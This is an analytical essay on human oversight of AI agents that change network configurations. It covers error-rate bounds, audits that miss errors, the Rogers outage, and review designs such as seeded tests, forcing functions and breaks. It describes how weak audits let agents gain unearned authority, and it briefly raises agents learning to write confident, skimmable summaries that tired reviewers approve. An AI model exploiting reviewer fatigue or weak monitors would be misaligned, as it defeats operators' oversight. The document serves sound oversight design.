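Setting a minimum for performance raises the question of how long a record has to be. Suppose an agent has made *n* changes without an error. If its true error rate is *p*, the probability of such a record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

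(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After 300 clean changes, the operator can rule out an error rate above about 1%, and after 3,000, a rate above about 0.1%. But an agent can still build such a record partly by luck. If all 50 agents in the example averaged one error per 1,000 changes, two or three of them would still produce 3,000 clean changes in a row.

One agent in the example sends reviewers about 1.6 routing-policy changes per shift, so it would need 1,875 shifts to reach 3,000, or more than five years at one shift a day. Each new model would restart the count. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* accepts that a local record can never justify wider authority for some actions, even if every observed outcome was clean.

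Pooling the records of all 50 agents would cut the time to about 38 shifts, but the formula assumes that errors are independent. Agents that run on the same model may share their mistakes, and 3,000 changes that repeat 30 situations a hundred times each may provide little more evidence than 30 changes would. The bound would then be nearer 10% than 0.1%. If the agents run on different models, one agent's record is weak evidence of another's reliability.

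The same arithmetic supports a fixed ceiling on an agent's authority. If an operator replaces the configuration of a core router ten times a year, it needs 30 years of changes without an error to support an error rate of 1%. For rare, irreversible changes, an operator can't gather enough evidence in a practical amount of time, and giving an agent more authority without that evidence is a guess.

If the operator finds one error in 3,000 changes, the bound rises only from 0.10% to 0.16%, and about 1,700 further clean changes bring it back down. The case for demoting an agent after a serious error therefore depends more on what caused the error than on how far it moved the bound. Until someone knows why the agent failed, the next hundred changes could contain the same fault.

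### When auditors miss errors

The calculation also assumes that someone verified each change and would have noticed an error. If auditors detect only a share *d* of errors, the bound becomes:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ (*n* × *d*)

If auditors catch every error, 3,000 clean audits support an error rate of at most 0.1%. If they catch only 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's testers stopped dangerous coding commands, the same audits support a limit of only about 0.7%. The operator then couldn't rule out that the agent's error rate is higher than that of the changes reviewers now see, one in 200 of which is harmful. The operator would need about 22,000 clean audits to support the 0.1% limit. Nobody has measured the detection rate of network auditors, so the 13.6% only illustrates how much missed errors can matter.

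Even the corrected formula relies on an average across kinds of error. Auditors may catch most syntax errors but never notice a routing change that causes trouble only at the evening peak. For that kind of error *d* is zero, so even a long run of clean audits is no evidence that the agent avoids it.

Poor audits can therefore earn an agent authority that it doesn't deserve. Suppose an agent makes a harmful change once in 200 times, and the operator will promote it after 1,000 audits without a finding:

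| Auditors' detection rate | Errors found on average | Chance of a spotless record | Error rate that a spotless record supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 84% | 4.2 | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 8% | 0.6% |
| 13.6% | 0.7 | 51% | 2.2% |

With the weakest auditors, the agent is promoted about half the time. The promotion then reduces the number of audits, which makes its remaining errors even harder to find. Suppose the auditors examine 1,000 changes a month and fatigue lowers their detection rate from 84% to 50%. They now find 2.5 errors a month instead of 4.2. The manager concludes that the agent has improved and halves the audits, so the number found drops to about 1.3. Reported errors have fallen by 70%, although the agent still makes as many errors as before.

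Reporting errors per audit instead of per month would correct for the smaller sample, but not for errors that tired auditors miss. Fewer audits might also let the auditors recover, but this would break the cycle only if tiredness caused the misses.

An operator can guard against this by including evidence that doesn't depend on reviewers' attention. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends comparing approvals with later rollbacks. If reviewers approve more changes unmodified and the rollback rate also rises, the operator shouldn't promote the agent.

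### Auditing what nobody approved

Once an agent has permission to act alone, its record stops growing unless someone checks some of its actions. The operator needs to check a random sample of the changes the agent made alone, and to choose that sample after the agent has acted. Checking only flagged changes isn't enough, because the flagging rule misses some errors.

The sample has to be large enough to contain some errors. If a share *p* of the changes is harmful, the number needed for a 95% chance of including at least one is:

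*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

At a prevalence of 0.5%, this gives 598 changes, which take about 30 hours to audit at three minutes each. The four reviewers in the example have a combined eight free hours per shift, so the audit would fill all their spare time for nearly four shifts, although it can wait until they are less busy.

Auditors can miss a harmful change even when it is in the sample. Those who catch 84% of errors need to review 712 changes for a 95% chance of finding a harmful one, and those who catch 13.6% need to review about 4,400, which takes 220 hours. The changes that go through automatically should also be safer than those the rules escalate. If only one in 2,000 is harmful, even perfect auditors need to review about 6,000.

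The operator also learns little about rare types of change from a simple random sample. If 1% of the automatic changes affect core routers, a sample of 598 will contain about six of those changes. The operator should sample each type separately and audit a larger share of the types that could do the most damage. Some types may be so rare that auditing every change is easier than working out a sample.

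### The sixth phase of the Rogers upgrade

On 8 July 2022, the Canadian operator Rogers lost its wireless and wireline services across the country for about 26 hours. The outage affected more than 12 million customers, and emergency calls failed. Canada's telecom regulator, the CRTC, later commissioned a review, according to the trade publication Cartt.ca. That review, Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), confirms that an algorithm had lowered the risk rating of the change that caused the outage because earlier changes had gone well. The algorithm applied the same reasoning as a rule that gives an AI agent more authority because of its record, although the review doesn't attribute any of this to an AI agent.

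Rogers was upgrading the core of its network in seven phases and had initially rated the whole process "High" risk. The first five phases went smoothly, so the algorithm reduced the rating of the sixth to "Low". Staff therefore didn't have to examine the change more closely, get senior approval or test it in a laboratory. In this phase, they deleted a filter from the distribution routers to tidy up the configuration. The filter had limited how much routing information reached the core routers. Without it, they received more than they could process and crashed within minutes.

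Five successes would have been weak evidence even if all the phases had been alike. The exact 95% bound, which is more accurate than 3 ÷ *n* for so few trials, allows a failure rate as high as 45%. The sixth phase was also a different kind of change. The earlier phases can't have shown how the core routers would cope without the filter, because nobody had removed it yet.

The filter also shows how a record earned under supervision can make an agent look safer than it is. Rogers' earlier phases succeeded while a safeguard was in place, and the sixth removed it. Similarly, suppose one in 200 of an agent's changes is harmful, and reviewers at an approval gate stop 84% of the harmful ones. Only one change in 1,250 then harms the network. If the operator mistakes this for the agent's own error rate and removes the gate, about six times as many harmful changes will reach the network.

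A separate record for each type of action would have helped Rogers, provided someone classified the change correctly. The staff were cleaning up configuration files, which sounds harmless. A rule should therefore classify a change by what the diff alters, such as a filter that protects the core, rather than by the purpose an engineer or agent gives.

Bilal and colleagues' risk score might not have kept the sixth phase under full review by itself. Suppose the three weights are equal and the phase has the largest possible blast radius and no test coverage. If the algorithm counts it as familiar because of the earlier phases, its novelty is 0 and its risk is 0.67, so a limit of 0.7 would let it through. Like the trust score, the risk score is a weighted sum, so a good record can offset a huge blast radius. A fixed ceiling on blast radius would have kept the change under full review, and so would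 a rule that no untested change to the core can count as low risk.

It is uncertain whether full review would have prevented the outage. Rogers' change process included parameter audits, which failed to flag the error. A laboratory test would have revealed the error only if the equipment reproduced the live network's load, which is why Xona Partners recommend that operators make their laboratories match their networks. Rogers has since introduced a new risk algorithm and more laboratory testing. According to the CRTC's letter to a Rogers vice president, *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* (2024), the company's measures have addressed the cause.

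One of those measures, a limit on how much routing information the core routers would accept, would have worked whatever the risk rating. The routers had no such limit, and Xona Partners found that one could have prevented the failure. An operator that wants to give its agents more authority should set such limits first, because they protect the network even when an agent's record is misleading.

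## Designing review so that attention lasts

However tightly an operator limits its agents' authority, engineers will still have to review some changes, and many of these will be the ones that could do the most damage. Mitchell and colleagues' inventory of ways to keep reviewers attentive has six groups: friction that makes people think, rules about which decisions need a person, monitoring of reviewers, training, scheduling, and the design of the reviewer's role. Most of the ideas come from earlier research and a few are new proposals, but the inventory doesn't rank them by strength of evidence.

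The table lists the main remedies by the cause of misses each addresses. None of the tests involved network engineers reviewing agents' changes.

| Cause of misses | Remedy | Tests on people |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that hides the problem | Show the effect of a whole plan, with doubts first | A few, with no clear gain in accuracy |
| Habituation | Group repeated changes into one decision | Indirect evidence from hospital reminders |
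| Automation complacency and bias | Have reviewers form a judgement before they see the agent's | Several, with mixed results |
| Automation complacency | Hand the task back to the person from time to time | Gains in a flight simulation |
| Low-prevalence effect | Plant harmful changes and tell reviewers how they did | Gains in laboratory searches |
| Vigilance decrement | Breaks | Gains in watchkeeping tasks |
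| Fading skill | Practice without the agent | Mostly professional advice |
| Overload at busy times | Send people less when their estimated load is high | None for the design described below |

### What a reviewer should see

An approval prompt often shows a single command, even when a repair involves several. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the agent finish a logical unit of work and present it as one diff. Suppose the 60 changes an hour in the example network come in related groups of three, and reviewing a group takes six minutes instead of the nine needed to review its changes separately. The four reviewers' utilisation then falls from 75% to 50%. If harmful changes fall in different groups, about one group in 67 contains one, so a larger share of reviews also involve a harmful change.

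Grouping changes can lead a reviewer to miss one bad line among several good ones, and a refusal holds up the whole group. An operator should therefore group only changes that serve one purpose and can be rolled back together.

Reviewers can also judge a plan before any work starts, as Claude Code's users do, but showing people a plan doesn't ensure that they read it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people reviewed an AI's plan together with the draft it had written. Only four started with the plan, while five went to the draft first and three used the plan just for reference. A network agent may also depart from an approved plan, so software has to compare each command with the plan before the command runs.

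The reviewer needs to know what a change will do to the network, whatever the unit of review. Wu and colleagues' automated approver improved greatly once it could see the effects of a command, but the evidence for people is weaker. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that shows what the user wants to change, what must stay the same and what the application currently displays. It also labels each action as reversible, irreversible or "compensatable", meaning a further action can make up for it. In the study, 37 people supervised an agent on office tasks, once with this interface and once through a chat window. The researchers replayed the same agent behaviour both times.

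With the new interface, average trust rose from 4.4 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale, and participants' sense of control over recovery rose from 4.6 to 5.6. Eleven people used the rollback function, compared with two in the chat condition. Participants also answered 85% of questions about the application's state correctly, compared with 73%, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The agent behaved identically in both conditions, so the extra trust did not reflect better behavior by the agent. An operator that adopts such a display should test whether reviewers catch more harmful changes, because they may simply feel better about approving those changes.

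The effort of checking matters too. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task. A link to the exact packet counter that supports a diagnosis is therefore more useful than a well-written paragraph about it. Failed checks and open questions should come first, so that a reviewer who stops reading early has still seen them. This ordering is plausible but unproven, and showing people an agent's assumptions, as described earlier, didn't make them noticeably more accurate.

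The reviewer should also see whether anyone has tested the rollback. In a very small set of automated tests by Yang and colleagues, their system, which was built for recovery, restored the protected earlier state in four of six trials and failed in the other two. Two ordinary agents had no function for restoring that state and never did so in eight trials.

### One routing change, before and after

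In the example of the failing link, the agent proposes to undo an engineer's change to a routing weight because the change overloaded a small link. Suppose the engineer was moving traffic off the larger link because a maintenance crew will disconnect it at three o'clock. The agent's repair would stop the packet loss for an hour and then cause an outage.

| | Before the redesign | After the redesign |
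|---|---|---|
| Unit of review | A separate prompt for each router | One plan for both routers |
| First line | "All checks passed" | "No ticket explains why an engineer changed this weight at 1:40" |
| Change | Routing weight from 50 to 10 | The same, with a link to the full diff |
| Effect on the small link | Not shown | Demand falls from 120% to 30% of capacity |
| Effect on the large link | Not shown | Load rises from 35% to 58% of capacity |
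| What must stay the same | Not shown | Branch offices can reach the payment system: confirmed. Large link stays in service tonight: not confirmed |
| Rollback | "Restore previous weight" | Tested in the network model at 2:05. Traffic returns to the small link, which will lose packets again |

With the old screen, a careful reviewer could confirm that 10 was the earlier weight and would probably approve. The new screen gives the reviewer a reason to open the maintenance calendar or phone the engineer, and either would reveal the problem.

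The redesign works here only because somebody wrote a rule that flags unexplained changes by engineers. If most changes lack a ticket, the same warning will appear all night and reviewers will learn to ignore it. The operator should count how often each kind of warning precedes a real problem and drop the kinds that never do.

### Making people think before they approve

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people think through a decision before making it. Buçinca and colleagues tested three in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time.

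Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. With the forcing functions, participants had to decide first and could then revise their answer, had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. These are the results for the choice of ingredient, from 199 people:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
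| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of right answers, but people with no AI did even better. For the full decision, which included the replacement, forcing reduced agreement with wrong suggestions only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

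Forcing didn't improve performance over all questions either. Judging by the figures, people with forcing functions did slightly worse when the AI was right, at about 67% compared with 72%. That gap may be due to chance, but it would matter in a network where agents are nearly always right. If forcing had the same effects there, reviewers would make about 50 extra mistakes on harmless changes for every extra harmful change they stopped. Where one in 20 changes is harmful, the ratio would be about five to one. Forcing is therefore easier to justify for the riskiest changes than for all changes.

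When the AI was wrong, participants did best with the designs they least trusted and least preferred, so an operator that chooses its approval screen by a satisfaction survey could end up with the one that lets the most errors through. Forcing also didn't help everyone equally. It reduced agreement with the AI's wrong choice of ingredient from 77% to 57% among people who enjoy demanding thought, and from 50% to 37% among the others, though the second drop could be chance.

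Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* reports that three forcing functions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in a study of 373 people who made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed most clearly among people who don't enjoy demanding thought. Clinicians have also tried to learn such strategies and apply them unprompted. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, a checklist improved medical students' diagnoses in one study, but training in forcing strategies didn't reduce their errors in another. Training relies on people to remember the strategy, so these studies are weaker evidence about software that imposes it.

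The study closest to agent oversight is Ghosh and colleagues' main experiment, in which 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted flaw. Before giving feedback, one group had to identify the assumptions behind a step in the plan, and another had to consider what would happen if an important step changed. A third group did both, and a control group did neither.

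People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work less often than people who considered a changed step. But neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the experiment doesn't show that either question helps. After Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group had lower odds of giving accurate feedback than the control group. Participants rated the combination of both questions as the most helpful, although it produced no clear gain in accuracy, so reviewers' opinions of a prompt are a poor guide to whether it helps.

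For the routing change, the approval screen could first show the packet loss and recent changes, ask what the reviewer would do, and show the agent's proposal only after the reviewer answers. A mandatory delay by itself is less promising, because a delay before answering didn't help people find rare targets. The 30-second wait in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment came before the advice, so participants could use it to form their own view.

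Mitchell and colleagues also list written prompts at high-stakes moments, such as asking what assumption an approval rests on. A tired reviewer can answer "looks fine" every time. A question with a checkable answer, such as which link will carry more traffic after the change, would be harder to answer without thinking, though nobody seems to have tested this in a network. If written prompts add a minute to each of the 60 reviews an hour, the four reviewers' utilisation reaches 100%. If only the riskiest tenth of reviews include them, utilisation rises to 77.5%.

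### Planting harmful changes

Airports have long used seeded tests. In threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener then sees a message that the threat was artificial, whether or not they reported it. This gives screeners practice and feedback on items that almost never appear in real luggage, and the airport can measure how often they detect the inserted threats.

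Laboratory results suggest that the frequency of the tests matters. In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that brief bursts of searches with frequent targets and full feedback reduced the low-prevalence effect. The bursts kept people willing to report targets during the long stretches in between, when targets were rare and there was no feedback.

Occasional planted changes in the example network would alter reviewers' expectations less than a burst of practice changes would. Ten tests per shift would raise the share of harmful items in the queue from one in 200 to about one in 40, still far below the 50% that researchers often use as high prevalence. The tests would add half an hour of work in total across the four reviewers. A burst would take longer here than in visual search experiments, because each network review takes minutes rather than seconds. If each reviewer judged ten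 practice changes, half of them harmful, the team would use two of its eight free hours per shift.

Even ten seeded tests per shift are useful for measurement, because they cut the time needed to collect 60 harmful changes from 25 shifts to about five. Estimating one reviewer's detection rate to within ten percentage points takes about 50 tests if the rate is near 84%, or some 20 shifts at two or three tests per shift. Seeded tests can therefore show within a week or two that a team is missing too much, but they can't identify a tired individual on a particular night.

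A planted change must never reach a router, even if the reviewer approves it, so the test should exist only in the review software and have no credentials for any device. The operator must also keep planted errors out of the agents' records, because otherwise an agent could lose authority for a mistake it did not make.

The tests also have to resemble changes that cause real harm. If planted changes always lack an open ticket, reviewers will learn to look for the missing ticket. Real incidents and near misses are a better source of test items than scenarios engineers invent, though they leave out failures that nobody has seen.

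### Handing the work back

In 1996, Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested a remedy for complacency in a flight simulation like that of the 1992 experiment, with software that monitored the engines. The new experiment had three 30-minute sessions. During the first 40 minutes, people caught few of the software's failures.

Some participants then monitored the engines by hand for ten minutes. In one group, everyone did this at a scheduled time. In another, only those whose detection had fallen short of a set standard did. When the software took over again, both groups caught significantly more of its failures over the remaining 40 minutes.

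For a network reviewer, manual control would mean diagnosing a fault and drafting the change without the agent. Doing this for the same proportion of time, ten minutes in every 90, would take each reviewer about 53 minutes in an eight-hour shift. That would raise the four reviewers' utilisation from 75% to 86%, and adding a fifth reviewer would lower it to 71%. Seeded tests could reduce the time needed by identifying who needs manual work, as long as the operator judges each reviewer on many tests rather than one miss.

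It is uncertain how well the result applies to network operations. The participants monitored a few gauges, and the experiment ended 40 minutes after the manual period, so it is unknown whether one such period would help for a whole shift. A network operator should schedule manual periods for routine work, such as port changes on a quiet night, and not during a fault that is blocking emergency calls. The automated checks should stay on, since people can also make mistakes when they draft changes by hand.

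Manual work may also preserve skill, but that requires months of practice on harder problems. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed, after an analysis of flight data found more errors in manual handling. The advice came from that pattern in the data, not from a trial. Mitchell and colleagues likewise recommend regular work without AI, along with training on which errors to expect from an agent and how to tell correct output from merely fluent output.

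Working on routine port changes would maintain few of the skills a reviewer needs for a rare routing failure. Engineers could practise those skills on a laboratory copy of the network in which an instructor has planted a fault. An operator might want such practice before anyone notices a decline, because the doctors who worked with AI found fewer growths afterwards.

### Breaks and rotation

Mackworth found that his watchkeepers kept up their initial performance if they alternated half-hour watches with half-hour rests. Switching to different work may help less. William Helton and Paul Russell reported in 2015 that complete rest restored performance on a vigilance task better than switching to another task did. A reviewer who moves from approving changes to auditing them is still reading diffs, so the operator shouldn't count the switch as a break.

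A 2016 paper by Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez analyzed four months of data from threat image projection at an airport, where the system planted fake threats for screeners to find. When baggage traffic was heavy, screeners missed more threats the longer they worked, and the decline began within ten minutes. There was no such decline when traffic was lighter. A screener may judge dozens of bags in ten minutes, while a network reviewer judges three changes, so the result doesn't set a time limit for network operations. But it suggests that breaks should depend on the amount of work as well as the time spent.

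Breaks reduce review capacity. If each of the four reviewers rests for ten minutes in every hour, utilisation rises from 75% to 90%, and the mean wait rises from 1.5 minutes to about six. With a fifth reviewer and the same breaks, utilisation would be 72%.

Rotation also limits how long any one person depends on the same agent, and it keeps engineers in practice when they alternate between review and hands-on work. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that several people share the oversight of long or high-stakes tasks. One strength of breaks, rotation, planted errors and audits, according to Mitchell and colleagues, is that they don't depend on the reviewer's judgement at that moment. A tired reviewer may not notice being tired, but will still take a break if one is scheduled.

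### Adapting to the reviewer's state

A fixed timetable is the same on a quiet night as during a major outage. An adaptive system estimates how much a reviewer can handle at the moment and adjusts the work to match. Earlier systems mostly based this estimate on brain activity, heart rate or errors. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites laboratory results with an accuracy above 90%, but these required body sensors or eye-tracking cameras.

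Conklin and colleagues propose estimating a person's load from what is happening around them. Their example is a technician on a submarine who watches for cyberattacks on nearly a thousand networked devices while helping to track other vessels. The submarine already records its depth, its manoeuvres and the number of vessels nearby. Under the proposed rules, more than 15 tracked vessels or at least three manoeuvres in an hour indicate a high load.

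The system combines this estimate with the risk of each alert and chooses one of four actions. It can handle the alert automatically and keep a log, show the technician the single riskiest step in the AI's reasoning, request a full audit, or send the case to experts on shore if the submarine has a connection. As the technician's load rises, less important alerts stop reaching them.

Busy periods can also be dangerous, so Conklin and colleagues estimate exposure to attack separately from workload. An active outside connection raises exposure, so the system sends the technician more alerts. During an emergency manoeuvre without an outside connection, workload is high and exposure is low, so minor alerts can wait.

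No experiment has tested this design. Conklin and colleagues present its central claim, that such records predict how well people review, as a hypothesis. The thresholds are also provisional. An attacker might create a flood of alerts to make the technician seem overloaded. Conklin and colleagues exclude some alert counts from their load rules for this reason, but they still list alert volume as an input to the capacity estimate.

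A network operator could estimate reviewers' load from the number of open incidents, recent alarms and customer calls. But it couldn't safely skip review of minor changes when load is high, the way a system can hide alerts, because an unreviewed change still alters the network. Minor changes should wait until the load falls, since reviewers are likely to be overloaded during a major fault, when the network is least able to absorb another mistake.

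Conklin and colleagues recognise that their system could itself cause complacency, because people who see only what it selects may come to trust the selection. They require it to keep every hidden item for audit and to send people some items it would normally handle alone.

### Surveillance, gaming and false alarms

Reviewers have reason to object to this measurement. Mitchell and colleagues call monitoring reviewers a form of workplace surveillance and warn that employers could reuse the data to evaluate performance. Estimating load from the network's own records avoids body sensors, but logs of how long each engineer reads and how often they refuse can be just as revealing. The EU's AI Act also lists systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour as high-risk, so a program that monitors reviewers could create legal duties that the network agent itself doesn't.

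An operator can reduce the intrusion by reporting results for the whole team, deleting individual records after a short time and agreeing in advance that a missed test leads to rest or training. Team averages can hide one person who needs help, but reviewers who expect punishment have a strong reason to manipulate the measurements, which would make individual records less useful.

Most of the proposed signals are easy to fake. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether review times shrink while approval rates stay the same, whether reviewers disagree with the agent less over time, and whether they ask for more evidence when the stakes rise. A reviewer can leave the evidence trace open without reading it, or refuse a few harmless changes to seem independent. Seeded tests are harder to fake because they have a right answer, but someone who refuses everything would pass them all, so the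 operator also has to look at refusals of harmless changes.

Incentives outside the measurements matter too. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers not benefit from an approval or have output targets. In a network operations centre, this would rule out an approver whose bonus depends on closing tickets quickly.

The agent can also adapt to the reviewer. If a developer trains agents on which changes people approve, tired reviewers may teach them to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues propose checking whether an agent's style shifts as its reviewers tire, a new idea that they do not test. A simpler precaution is to leave approvals out of the training data unless someone has verified the outcome.

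Any measure of tiredness will also raise false alarms. If reviewers are too tired to work well in 10% of their hours, and a monitor flags 80% of those hours and 10% of the others, more than half of its warnings will be wrong. A single missed test is no better as a warning, because an attentive reviewer who catches 84% of harmful changes and gets two or three tests a shift will miss at least one test in about a third of shifts.

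How much a false alarm matters depends on the response. If every warning leads to a 15-minute break, the four reviewers together lose about 1.4 hours per shift and their utilisation rises from 75% to 78%, which is tolerable. If every warning leads to a reprimand, or lets agents act without approval while the reviewer rests, the same monitor would do real harm.

### Fitting the remedies into a shift

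Several of these remedies take reviewers' time, so an operator that adopts them all could cause the overload it wants to prevent. The four reviewers in the example have a combined 32 working hours per shift. The table adds up the time the remedies take, with and without the assumed saving from reviewing related changes together.

| Hours per shift, four reviewers | Changes reviewed singly | Changes reviewed in groups of three |
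|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 24 | 16 |
| Ten seeded tests | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| An extra minute of forced reasoning on the riskiest tenth | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Manual work, ten minutes in every 90 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Breaks, ten minutes in every hour | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Total | 34.2 | 26.2 |

The work fits into the shift only because grouping related changes saves review time, leaving nearly six hours for delays and busy periods. But this assumes that people can review three related changes together in six minutes as well as they can review them separately in nine. An operator should test this assumption first by planting harmful changes in both kinds of review and comparing how many the reviewers catch. If they miss more when changes are grouped, the operator will need extra reviewers or fewer escalated changes to have time for the other remedies.
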